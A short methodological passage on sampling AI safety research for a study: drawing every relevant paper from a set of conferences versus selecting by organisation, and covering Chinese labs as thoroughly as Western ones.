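A study can avoid choosing organisations by taking every relevant paper from a set of conferences, as *Mind the Gap!* did with 12. This treats papers from Wuhan and Berkeley alike, but it leaves out preprints and reports on company websites, where a lot of frontier safety research appears. The best collection would combine this method with selection by organisation, and would search for Chinese labs as thoroughly as for Western ones, starting with Concordia's catalogue of Chinese groups.
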